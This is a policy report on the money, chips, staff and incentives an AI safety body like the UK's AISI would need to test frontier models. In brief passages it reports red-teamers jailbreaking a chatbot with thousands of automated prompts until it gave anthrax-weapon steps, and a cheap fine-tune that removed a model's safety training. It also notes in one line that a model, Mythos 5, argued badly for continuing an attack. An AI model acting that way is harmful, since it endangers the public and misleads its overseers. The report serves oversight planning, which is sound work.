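Developers charge for use by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, and count both what the model reads and what it writes. AISI's cyber evaluation of December 2026, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, gives a recent price for a hard test. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and told each model to take administrative control of its research systems, starting from a single machine with no passwords. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and its median run took 15.4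 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

Even at the higher price, 100 runs cost about $43,000, which is less than a year's pay for most engineers who could design such a test. The price per run does not include the work of building the network, which AISI did with the security company SpecterOps. Future tests may also cost more per run. AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. A harder version would probably take more tokens, and testers who correct a fault like the router's have to pay for the runs again.

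Time can limit testing more than money does. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even in a full week, testers could fit in only about three rounds of 42-hour runs if each round built on the results of the last, though they could start many runs at once if the developer's servers allowed it.

Testing is also becoming more expensive, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* draws on 78 of the institute's own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. If a task would take a skilled person ten times as long, a model needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions.

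If testers set the token limit too low, they record unfinished attempts as failures. About 8 per cent of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens. In one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million. AISI also estimates the longest cyber task that a model can complete four times out of five. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased that estimate from about 2 hours to 14.

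The cost of testing a model depends heavily on how many tokens each attempt may use. When AISI compared open and closed models, it used 70 tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or at most 875 million tokens per model. At about $2.30 per million tokens, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in December, that is roughly $2,000 per model. With a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, the cost rises to as much as $40,000. With a limit of a billion, which one recent model used on software that would take an engineer weeks to write, it rises to as much as $800,000. A body that tested 20 models a year at that limit might spend $16m.

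Some of this spending would be wasted. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, and to find the smallest budget that still gives a reliable answer. The price of running a model at a given level of ability also falls quickly. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a cyber test of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a safety body that tests the newest closed model has to pay whatever that model costs to run.

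Fine-tuning can cost almost nothing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. Retraining a large model to bring out its full ability takes far more data and chip time, but still much less than training it from scratch.

Interpretability research, the study of how a model works internally, needs more hardware because the whole model has to fit in the chips' memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so researchers need at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips before they record anything. Thorough work needs much more computing power and storage. In 2024, Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope, a set of tools for identifying what the activations, or internal activity, of its small Gemma 2 models represent. The project used about 15 per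 cent as much compute as training the nine-billion-weight version, and stored more than 20 million gigabytes of activations.

Training a frontier model from scratch costs more than any safety body has to spend. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The computing cluster for such a run would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. Smaller models take less computing power to train. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), not counting earlier experiments.

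### What a budget like AISI's would buy

AISI puts its funding at £66m per financial year. DSIT (2026), the science department that has housed AISI, included £240m for the institute in its research budget for the four years from April 2026, an average of £60m a year. In October 2026, the government promised AISI an extra £120m, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. If that money covers the same four years, AISI will have about £90m a year. The equivalent American agency gets $10m, according to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*.

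In this rough example, a body with AISI's £66m spends a third of it on compute and rents chips at $2.50 an hour, with the pound at $1.33. Each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

- A third of £66m is £22m, or about $29.3m.
- At $2.50 an hour, $29.3m buys about 11.7 million chip-hours.
- A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 1,300 chips running all year.
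- At 1.5 kilowatts each, they draw about 2 megawatts.

The one-third share and the hourly price are assumptions. The number of chips changes in proportion to the share and in inverse proportion to the price. At $5 an hour, the body would have about 650 chips. At the original price, a third of the American agency's $10m would pay for only about 150.

The largest working AI data centre is Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*. That is more than 450 times the power the safety body would use in the example. The body would be closer in size to public research machines, as its 1,300 chips would be about a quarter of the 5,448 in Isambard-AI, the British government's AI supercomputer in Bristol.

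This is enough for most of what a safety body does. At eight chips each, it could run about 160 copies of a trillion-weight open model at once, or perhaps half as many if it left room to record activations. It could fine-tune models all year. If it spent the $29.3m on closed models instead, it could buy about 68,000 runs of the December cyber test at GPT-6 Astra's price. The body would probably run out of good tests and people to read the results long before it ran out of money.

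It could also train its own models to study, such as one with a deliberately hidden flaw. A year's 11.7 million chip-hours would cover about four final runs the size of DeepSeek V3's. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022, the year's total would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If the body used its chips for nothing else for a year, it could train one model a little above that threshold, which the largest models probably crossed in 2023.

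A body with this compute budget could not train a frontier model. The leading training run of 2026 would use up almost 38 years of the budget. The body also could not study a frontier model as thoroughly as Google DeepMind studied Gemma 2, even if a developer handed over the weights. If that work again took 15 per cent of the cost of training, it would cost about $165m, more than five years of the budget. To do interpretability research on the largest models, the body would have to choose a few narrow questions or use the developer's own machines.

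### Suppliers and what they control

Abecassis and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI data that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. These shares are approximate because they are based on the large clusters that Epoch AI could identify. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 30 countries had public cloud data centres offering the chips used for AI.

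This concentration is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to train a frontier model, but much less of one for a safety body. The other G7 countries together had the equivalent of about 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, and the body in the example would need less than 2 per cent of them, so it could find enough outside the United States and China. It should worry more about who can interrupt or monitor its work.

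| Source of compute | Who pays | Who controls the queue | What the supplier can see | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental | The safety body | The cloud firm, under a contract | Usage and bills, and the data itself unless the chips encrypt it | The contract expires, the price rises or a government intervenes |
| National supercomputer | The host government | The government or its research funder | Users and job sizes, and often files | The government cuts the budget or changes its priorities |
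| Donated credits | The donor | The donor, as for other customers | The same as for a paying customer, including prompts if the credits are for a model | The credits run out and the donor does not renew them |
| Developer's own machines | The developer | The developer | Potentially everything | The developer reassigns the chips |
| Jointly owned facility | Member states | A council of members | Little, if the body runs the facility itself | Members stop paying or the host country obstructs it |

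Renting chips is the quickest way to start, and the body can add more for a busy month and return them afterwards. The main drawback is that the large cloud providers have a stake in the results of its research. Amazon has put $8 billion into Anthropic, Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google develops its own frontier models. Some chips can keep data encrypted while they process it, so the provider cannot read it, but the provider can still turn the machine off.

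The International Criminal Court offers a partial precedent for an international body losing an American service. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. Abecassis and colleagues accept renting compute as a way to begin, but say it creates substantial vulnerabilities over time. They advise minimizing the use of compute that is located outside the member states or owned by foreign companies. They were writing about a frontier training project, which could not easily move, but a safety body that rents 1,300 chips could divide them between two or three providers in different countries and keep copies of its data elsewhere.

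National supercomputers avoid the commercial conflict. AISI has priority access to the UK's public AI and supercomputing programmes, whose compute is worth more than £1.5 billion in total. Many researchers share that compute, and AISI's own part is much smaller. DSIT has committed £1 billion to increase the capacity of the public AI network 20-fold, and the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* promises £400m for new chips in the national AI supercomputer.

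Such promises depend on the government in power. In August 2024, a month after taking office, Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3bn of its predecessor's computing plans, including £800m for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In June 2025, it pledged up to £750m for a supercomputer there, as Out-Law News reported. Researchers who had planned to use the Edinburgh machine lost most of a year. Government reorganisations can also make such promises less secure. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while UK Research and Innovation, the agency that funds much of Britain's public research computing, would go to a new business and science department. AISI's priority access to computing would then depend on cooperation between the two departments.

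An international body would have lower priority on these machines than the national institute and local scientists. EuroHPC, the partnership through which the EU and European governments buy supercomputers, shares them more fairly. The EU's share of the time on each machine reflects its share of the cost, and the host country and its partners allocate the rest. Researchers apply for the EU's portion, and experts review the applications. Jupiter, a EuroHPC machine in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips, so 5 per cent of its time would nearly match the worked example. But a shared academic machine suits open-weight research better than confidential testing, because a developer is unlikely to put secret weights on a system with hundreds of outside users. Academic centres also often limit how long a job may run.

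### Donated credits

Companies often donate credits, which recipients spend on the donor's cloud or models. The credits cost the donor less than their announced value, which is based on the price customers would pay. The US National Science Foundation relied heavily on such gifts in January 2024, when it launched the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which was set up to give academics computing power, data and models. Microsoft offered $20m in cloud credits. Nvidia offered $30m, of which $24m was computing time. OpenAI offered up to $1m in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society.

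The government and its partners selected the projects, so a donor could not give its credits only to friendly researchers. But donors decided how much to offer and for how long. A federal task force had estimated that a full-scale NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The companies gave a small fraction of that and did not promise to continue.

AISI's Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, used a similar mixture. In July 2025, the UK government announced more than £15m for the project, including up to £5m in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Transformer reported that Anthropic was also supplying compute (*UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). AISI says the fund awarded more than £27m to over 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1m (*The Alignment Project*).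 The fund can also offer credits for running models through an API.

Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported in February that a second round of the project would follow later in the year. AISI has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A safety body with permanent staff cannot plan around a one-off grant, even if a researcher can finish an experiment on one.

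Grants of model credits are growing. CNA reported that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered a British biosecurity initiative up to £200m in credits. That maximum is about three times AISI's annual budget, and the actual amount could be lower. An offer of this size would remove any shortage of money for testing those two companies' models. It could also skew the work toward those models, because they would be free to test while other companies' models would be expensive. The developer's servers receive every prompt regardless of who pays, so the developer could keep the test questions unless the two sides agreed otherwise.

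### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

Some work can practically be done only on the developer's machines. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it is well placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, which outsiders often find difficult. A developer could let a safety body's testers use its chips, either on its premises or remotely. The developer would then have fewer chips for training or for paying customers.

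OpenAI made such a promise to its own staff. In July 2023, it announced a team called Superalignment, to be led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month, *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The same people said the company had never made clear how to count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent in each of four years, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Sam Altman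 replied publicly to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI did not publish figures showing how much computing power the team had received.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reported in January 2026 that the company had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If the pledge meant a fifth of the 2023 capacity, it came to 40 megawatts, or about 2 per cent of what OpenAI had two years later. That would still have been useful to a safety body, since it is 20 times the compute in the worked example.

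An outside body would be in a weaker position than OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose leaders included a founder of the company. It should therefore ask for a specific number of chip-hours each month on a named type of chip, a date for the first delivery, and a public record of what arrived. It could also ask for cash for any hours the developer fails to deliver. These terms would not make an unenforceable promise binding, but they would let everyone see when the developer had broken it, whereas outsiders in 2024 had to rely on anonymous sources.

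A grant of money is easier to measure than a pledge of computing power. OpenAI's $7.5m grant to the Alignment Project is tiny next to its 2023 pledge, but it would buy three million chip-hours at $2.50 an hour. Once OpenAI has paid the money, it cannot take the chips back for a product launch.

### A facility owned by member states

Ho and colleagues based their AI Safety Project on CERN, where member states pay according to national income and have one vote each on the council. Sharing costs suits testing well, because a twentieth member adds almost nothing to the bill. Abecassis and colleagues make the same point about training, whose cost does not depend on how many people later use the model.

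If ten members contributed on average what Britain spends on AISI, and the body again put a third into compute, it would have some 13,000 chips drawing about 20 megawatts, still only about 2 per cent of Colossus 2. Over ten years it would spend about $2.9 billion on compute, roughly half the projected cost of one leading cluster in 2026. Joint funding on this scale would let the body do much larger interpretability projects, but it would still have much less compute than the companies.

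Membership would also give the body some protection against a change of policy in any one country. CERN kept operating after Spain left in 1969, and Spain rejoined in 1983. A body that depended on one or two large contributors would have less protection. The country hosting the machines could still hold up electricity, building permits or staff visas.

At the start, members could pool their contributions in a common fund to buy a guaranteed share of one or two public supercomputers, on terms like EuroHPC's, and rent chips for busy periods. The body would not need to build its own data centre at that stage. Governments would take years to negotiate a site, and the chips might be out of date soon after the centre opened. The members would need a separate budget for running closed models, because a jointly owned facility could host one only if its developer agreed to put the weights there or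 the members trained a frontier model of their own.

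## How a safety body can recruit or borrow experts

Computing power is little use without people who know what to run on it. Testing a frontier model takes at least four kinds of skill. Machine-learning engineers run the model, fine-tune it and build the software for thousands of trials. Security specialists attack its safeguards and judge whether a cyberattack it planned would work. Biologists and chemists judge its answers about pathogens and poisons. Test designers make sure that a score measures what it is supposed to, which is easy to get wrong, as AISI's misconfigured router showed.

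Most tests need several of these skills. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in the Indian Express, describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. An engineer can build such an algorithm, but someone with a background in biology has to judge whether the instructions would work.

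People can learn many of these skills outside the large AI companies. A doctoral student can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish attacks on it. But only a developer's staff learn how the company trains its newest model, what its monitoring misses and which problems its engineers already know about. A safety body therefore needs some people who have worked for a developer, but it can find most of its staff elsewhere.

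### What safety bodies and developers pay

Developers pay much higher salaries than safety bodies. The table converts pounds at $1.33. Its figures for the AI Security Institute (AISI) come from the institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement that closed in September 2026, and its *Director AISI*, published in June. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised its post in August. The developers' figures are averages that Business Insider calculated in 2025 from American visa filings, which cover only 43 foreign employees and leave out bonuses and shares.

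| Employer and post | Yearly salary | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute, defence and national security post | £45,505–£51,241 | $61,000–$68,000 |
| AISI, lowest advertised technical level | £65,000–£75,000 | $86,000–$100,000 |
| AISI, middle technical level | £105,000–£115,000 | $140,000–$153,000 |
| AISI, highest technical level | £145,000 | $193,000 |
| AISI, director | £100,000–£162,500 | $133,000–$216,000 |
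| OpenAI, technical staff, 2025 average | – | $292,000 |
| Anthropic, technical staff, 2025 average | – | $387,500 |

AISI's best-paid engineers earn about half the average salary at Anthropic and two-thirds of the average at OpenAI. The comparison is rough because it compares London salaries with mostly Californian ones from a year earlier. The gap is probably wider than these figures suggest, because they leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary at a fast-growing developer.

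AISI can pay even this much only by adding a "technical allowance" to civil-service pay. At the highest level, a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 add up to £145,000. AISI also pays 28.97 per cent of the base salary, about £21,600, into the employee's pension. An engineer at this level can earn more than the director. Another AISI advertisement, reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, has the same maximum but a lower base salary, so AISI seems to have cut the allowance when base pay rose.

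CAISI and the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, have less freedom to offer high salaries. Most American federal staff cannot earn a salary above about $197,000. In 2024, the AI Office advertised technology specialist jobs with a basic salary of roughly €4,000 to €6,000 a month, plus allowances. An international body could set its own pay scale, but member governments might object to paying its engineers more than their own ministers.

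AISI has attracted well-known researchers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries. The paper relies on an article by the regulator that approved AISI's hiring scheme, which is not a neutral source, but individual cases support the claim. Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became AISI's chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination is important and under-resourced. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads AISI's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

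AISI also offers recruits early access to frontier models, plenty of compute and freedom from product deadlines. At the top grades, these attractions have to make up for well over $100,000 a year in lost salary. A safety body that lost its access to models would probably find it harder to recruit and keep staff.

### Hiring directly

Governments normally fill posts by open competition, which takes months. The researchers AISI wanted were used to starting a new job within about a week of applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 AISI took the problem to the Commission, which regulates appointments to the British civil service and can by law exempt a post from open competition if the needs of the service justify it. DSIT argued that AISI had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere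 in government had the skills.

The Commission tried out what it calls class approvals with AISI. A department usually needs the Commission's permission for each senior appointment made without open competition. A class approval gives permission for a type of role before the department has found candidates. In return, AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, keep to the agreed types of role and report regularly on whom it hired. The Commission started with a small number of posts and raised the limit as AISI's reporting improved. It has since extended the scheme to other organisations.

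The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI posts with senior-level pay from April to October 2025, including research engineers, a head of alignment and a chief information security officer. All were 24-month temporary appointments.

The safety body pays the expert's full salary under this arrangement and gets all of their working time. Towards the end of the contract, an engineer who will soon need another job may hesitate to publish harsh findings about the companies most likely to offer one. New recruits from a developer may still own its shares or be reluctant to criticise former colleagues. Britain has rules on the jobs that senior civil servants take after they leave, and in November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review that recommended modernising them.

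An international body would need its own rules on conflicts of interest. If it banned staff from joining a developer for several years after they leave, it would put off many of the people it most wants. It could instead require staff to declare any shares in developers and any job discussions with them, and take them off tests of the company concerned. This works only if the team is large enough for someone else to take over.

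Short contracts also mean that the body has to keep recruiting. In late November 2026, the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, described Irving and the research director, Yarin Gal, as having left their posts. The page listed no technical vacancies, which suggests that AISI was not struggling to fill posts, though it may have paused hiring.

### Secondments and dual appointments

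An expert on secondment works for the safety body for a fixed period while remaining employed by their original organisation. That employer may cover the salary itself, or the body may reimburse some or all of it. The body gains current knowledge of how another organisation works without having to match its pay or find the expert a permanent post.

British regulators already borrow people in this way. The Civil Service Commission's 2025 list includes 12 lawyers whom the Competition and Markets Authority borrowed from law firms for five to eight months. None of AISI's 15 posts on the list was a secondment. But AISI mentions secondments on its careers page, and the list excludes lower-paid staff, so the institute may use secondees for more junior work.

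An expert seconded from an AI developer would have a conflict of interest. An engineer on loan from Google DeepMind might have to test a Google model, or might study an unreleased OpenAI model and then go back to Google. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse access to a team that included that engineer. A safety body could assign developers' staff to research on open-weight models and keep them away from confidential testing of their competitors' models.

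Universities and governments are easier to borrow from. AISI's staff come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that it took an interim director from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. An international body could ask each member state to lend it a few people and keep paying them. Such loans could be the first step in the British prime minister's offer, published by 10 Downing Street, to open up AISI's expertise to other countries. But staff lent by governments may feel more loyal to their own country, and an American developer might worry that they would report its secrets home.

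In a dual appointment, an expert holds two jobs, and each employer normally pays for its share of the time. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) announced that Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, would divide her time between the institute and Downing Street. This gave AISI direct access to the prime minister. But Leung's two employers belong to the same government, whereas a researcher who worked for both OpenAI and a safety body would constantly have to decide what each could know about the other. The developer might also pay more for its half of the week than the safety body pays for the other half, and the researcher's shares in the developer would still give them a financial interest in its success.

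### Contracts and research grants

A safety body that needs a particular skill for one project can hire a firm that has it. SpecterOps helped AISI build its simulated company network, and AISI's red team works with Gray Swan, an AI security company. The firm can pay its experts market salaries, and the body gets specialists it could not keep busy all year.

The firm may also sell its services, or hope to sell them, to the developers whose models it is helping to test. The body could ask the firm for a list of its clients and leave the final judgement to its own staff, who would need enough expertise to recognise poor work. Contractors are most useful when they already know the body's tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, so a new body could find people who already know it.

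A grant lets a researcher stay on the payroll of a university or non-profit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced a £5m AISI programme in March 2025, with grants of up to £200,000 for researchers anywhere in the world. The body can fund work on a question it cares about, but it has little day-to-day control over that work, and the researcher cannot normally use the confidential access that a developer has given the body.

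Irving wrote that he and AISI's alignment team had reviewed more than 800 grant applications to the Alignment Project, from 42 countries. They considered about 100 very promising and estimated that they needed another £13m to £17m to fund them. AISI made just over 60 awards in the first round. So a safety body with more money for grants could probably fund more researchers to work on alignment without hiring anyone away from a developer.

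Reviewing 800 applications also takes scarce experts' time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and advise against overstretching them by making AISI a research funder. Grants can also create conflicts of interest, because researchers who depend on the Alignment Project's corporate donors may avoid questions that would embarrass those companies. The UK government named Bengio and the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser to the project's advisory board. Independent selection of projects would reduce this risk, but applicants could still guess what donors would like.

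### Whether a safety body drains the developers

A public institution that hires safety researchers away from developers may harm safety. Ho and colleagues raised this objection to their own proposal for an AI Safety Project. They argued that researchers may understand a system better when they work beside the people building it, and that developers need people in-house who can recognise a danger and argue for dealing with it.

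Ho and colleagues suggested that developers' safety researchers could take dual appointments or advisory roles in the Project while keeping their jobs. They also thought the problem might shrink over time if safety practice became an established profession separate from research and development. Aircraft inspection is one such profession, since inspectors do not have to work on the team that designs the aircraft.

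Since 2023, some experts have moved to AISI. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) reported the appointments of Irving and an Oxford professor. Irving was a senior alignment researcher at DeepMind, and his departure is the kind of loss Ho and colleagues had in mind. AISI also employs former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. But it has only a little over 100 technical staff, many of them from outside these companies, while the largest developers employ thousands of people. Most of the companies' safety staff have stayed, although the loss of a few experienced leaders could matter out of proportion to their number.

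AISI's staff also continue to help the developers. The red team shares the weaknesses it finds with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Davies said the companies try to fix them, report back and work with AISI to strengthen their systems. Researchers who stay at a developer may not get the resources they need. The leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team said it struggled to get compute.

The solution that Ho and colleagues proposed is harder to judge, because the best-known recruits changed employers and Leung's dual appointment is not with a developer. Advisory roles are easier to arrange because an adviser can comment on methods without seeing a competitor's model, but a few days of advice a year cannot replace a full-time engineer. On the evidence so far, the objection is a reason to avoid hiring a developer's whole safety team, but not a strong reason against having a separate body.

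Recruitment by an international body might harm national institutes more than developers. The institutes' staff already know how to test frontier models, earn less than developers' staff and have chosen public service, so they would be the easiest people to recruit. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts the American institute's staff at around a dozen in October 2024. An institute of that size could lose much of its capacity if three or four engineers left. Secondments would limit the damage, because staff would return with what they had learned.

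### Political control, nationality and clearance

Governments can also overrule a safety body's choice of staff. In April 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months. MeriTalk, citing the same newspaper, wrote that the White House acted after realising he had worked there.

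In the Commerce Department's milder account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still going through the process of joining when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. The accounts differ on whether Burns had started and who made the decision, but in both the government chose him and then changed its mind.

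Fall resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who had become head of CAISI's parent agency three weeks earlier, would also run the centre until the department found a new director. An official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported the same. CAISI kept working through these changes. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that it had made testing agreements with three more developers soon after Fall took over. The lasting damage may be to recruitment, because a researcher at a company in dispute with the government now has reason to doubt that a job at CAISI would last.

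Experience at a developer is one of the best qualifications for running a safety body, but in this case it seems to be why the director lost his job. An international body could protect its head with a fixed term that only a vote of the members can end early. This would make it harder for one government to dismiss the head, but any government could still try to block candidates because of their nationality or former employer.

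Nationality and security rules further limit whom AISI can hire. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Of the three levels of security vetting, the lower two usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. AISI's red team strongly prefers candidates eligible for the lowest level. The post advertised on IT Jobs Watch requires the middle level and a willingness to undergo the highest.

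These rules fit badly with short contracts. An engineer who moves from California to London on a 24-month appointment may become eligible for clearance just as the appointment ends. Until then, the engineer can do published research and many model tests for AISI, but not work that depends on secret intelligence.

The EU AI Office normally restricts its contract posts to EU citizens. An international body would have to recruit more widely, and it would have no clearance system that all its members accept. It could ask members to recognise each other's vetting, which close allies sometimes do, or give sensitive work only to people approved by the government concerned. Neither would satisfy a developer's home government that objects to any foreigner having access, as the US government did when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. A team from 20 countries might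 then have only a few people who could test the model it was set up to study.

### AI agents as partial substitutes

AI agents may be able to do some of the experts' work. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, AI agents that research how to make models behave as intended. The study compared the agents with people on ten target failures. The ideas of 28 human researchers, a group more than twice the size of the American institute's staff in 2024, covered seven of the ten. If agents can match or add to what such a group produces, a small body could investigate more possibilities than its own staff would think of.

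The study is weak evidence that a safety body could replace its staff. It used only ten failures, so one more success would raise the score by ten percentage points. The human figure also depends on who the 28 people were, how much time they had and what they knew about the models. The researchers could check ideas against a fixed list of failures, but a safety body often has to look for problems that nobody has listed. Even with the right idea, someone still has to run a sound experiment and decide whether the result is serious enough to delay a release. Anthropic sells the kind of system it was studying, so other groups should repeat the work before a safety body relies on it.

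AISI has difficulty finding people to design good tests and read the results, and AI agents might help with both. Even modest success would change what a safety body should ask for, because a body that could not match developers' salaries could use some of its compute and model access to make up for the engineers it failed to hire. An AISI engineer at the highest level costs about £166,600 ($222,000) a year with pension, which would pay for about 1,300 runs of AISI's December cyber test at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra. The body would still need experts to choose the questions and check the agents' work, and people whom companies and governments trust to handle secrets.

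AI agents can have conflicts of interest too. Mythos 5 produced bad arguments for continuing an attack, and an agent with a similar bias could produce bad arguments that a model is safe. If one developer supplied both the agent and the model under test, they might share a flaw that the test would miss. The body could compare agents from several developers and use open-weight ones for routine work. If it relied on a single developer, it could lose much of its research capacity at the same time as its access to the model it was testing.

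## What a safety body can offer companies in return

A developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model loses time before launch and risks leaks of the model or its secrets. Few laws outside the EU require such testing, so a developer will agree only if it expects to gain more than it loses. A safety body might offer secret knowledge of threats, skilled testing, a result that others believe, or one test that several countries accept. It might also offer legal protection for working with rivals, or a better chance of avoiding stricter rules.

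Only governments can supply some of these benefits. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for American federal law, lists what the US government has that no company can replicate: classified intelligence, expertise in defence against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, secure computing environments, and the ability to coordinate with other countries. OpenAI was lobbying when it published this list, so the blueprint is better evidence of what a developer wants than of good policy.

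### Secret knowledge of threats

A company's own staff cannot tell whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the facts they would need to check the model's answers are secret. In 2024, Anthropic began letting the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, test its models. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had built a filter to tell dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. This is probably the clearest case of a company giving access in order to benefit from classified knowledge, because Anthropic could not have bought that knowledge anywhere.

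OpenAI wants more help of this kind. Its blueprint asks the security agencies to lend staff and data to CAISI, the American testing centre, and to give it access to computers cleared for secret work. Khan (2026) responds to these ideas in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, that shares the blueprint's title. She agrees that these assets are real but points out that the government has no usable system of clearances and data-sharing for using them in a model test. Getting intelligence to the testers may be harder than gathering it. The company may also learn less than it hoped, since a tester can often report only that a model contains dangerous information, without explaining what it is.

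### Skilled testing and a result that others believe

Free testing saves a developer little money, because even AISI's hardest cyber tests cost only a few hundred dollars a run. The developer gains much more from the flaws that testers find. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said it had fixed both within one business day.

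OpenAI has also used outside testers repeatedly. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that they added "an additional layer of validation". It had given early versions of its o3 model to the British and American institutes and to private testers. OpenAI says it has supported such early testing since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of deception, cyberattack, laboratory planning and long tasks done without supervision. The company probably benefits from this testing, since it keeps arranging it. But several of the testers were private organisations, so a safety body has to offer skill or knowledge that they lack.

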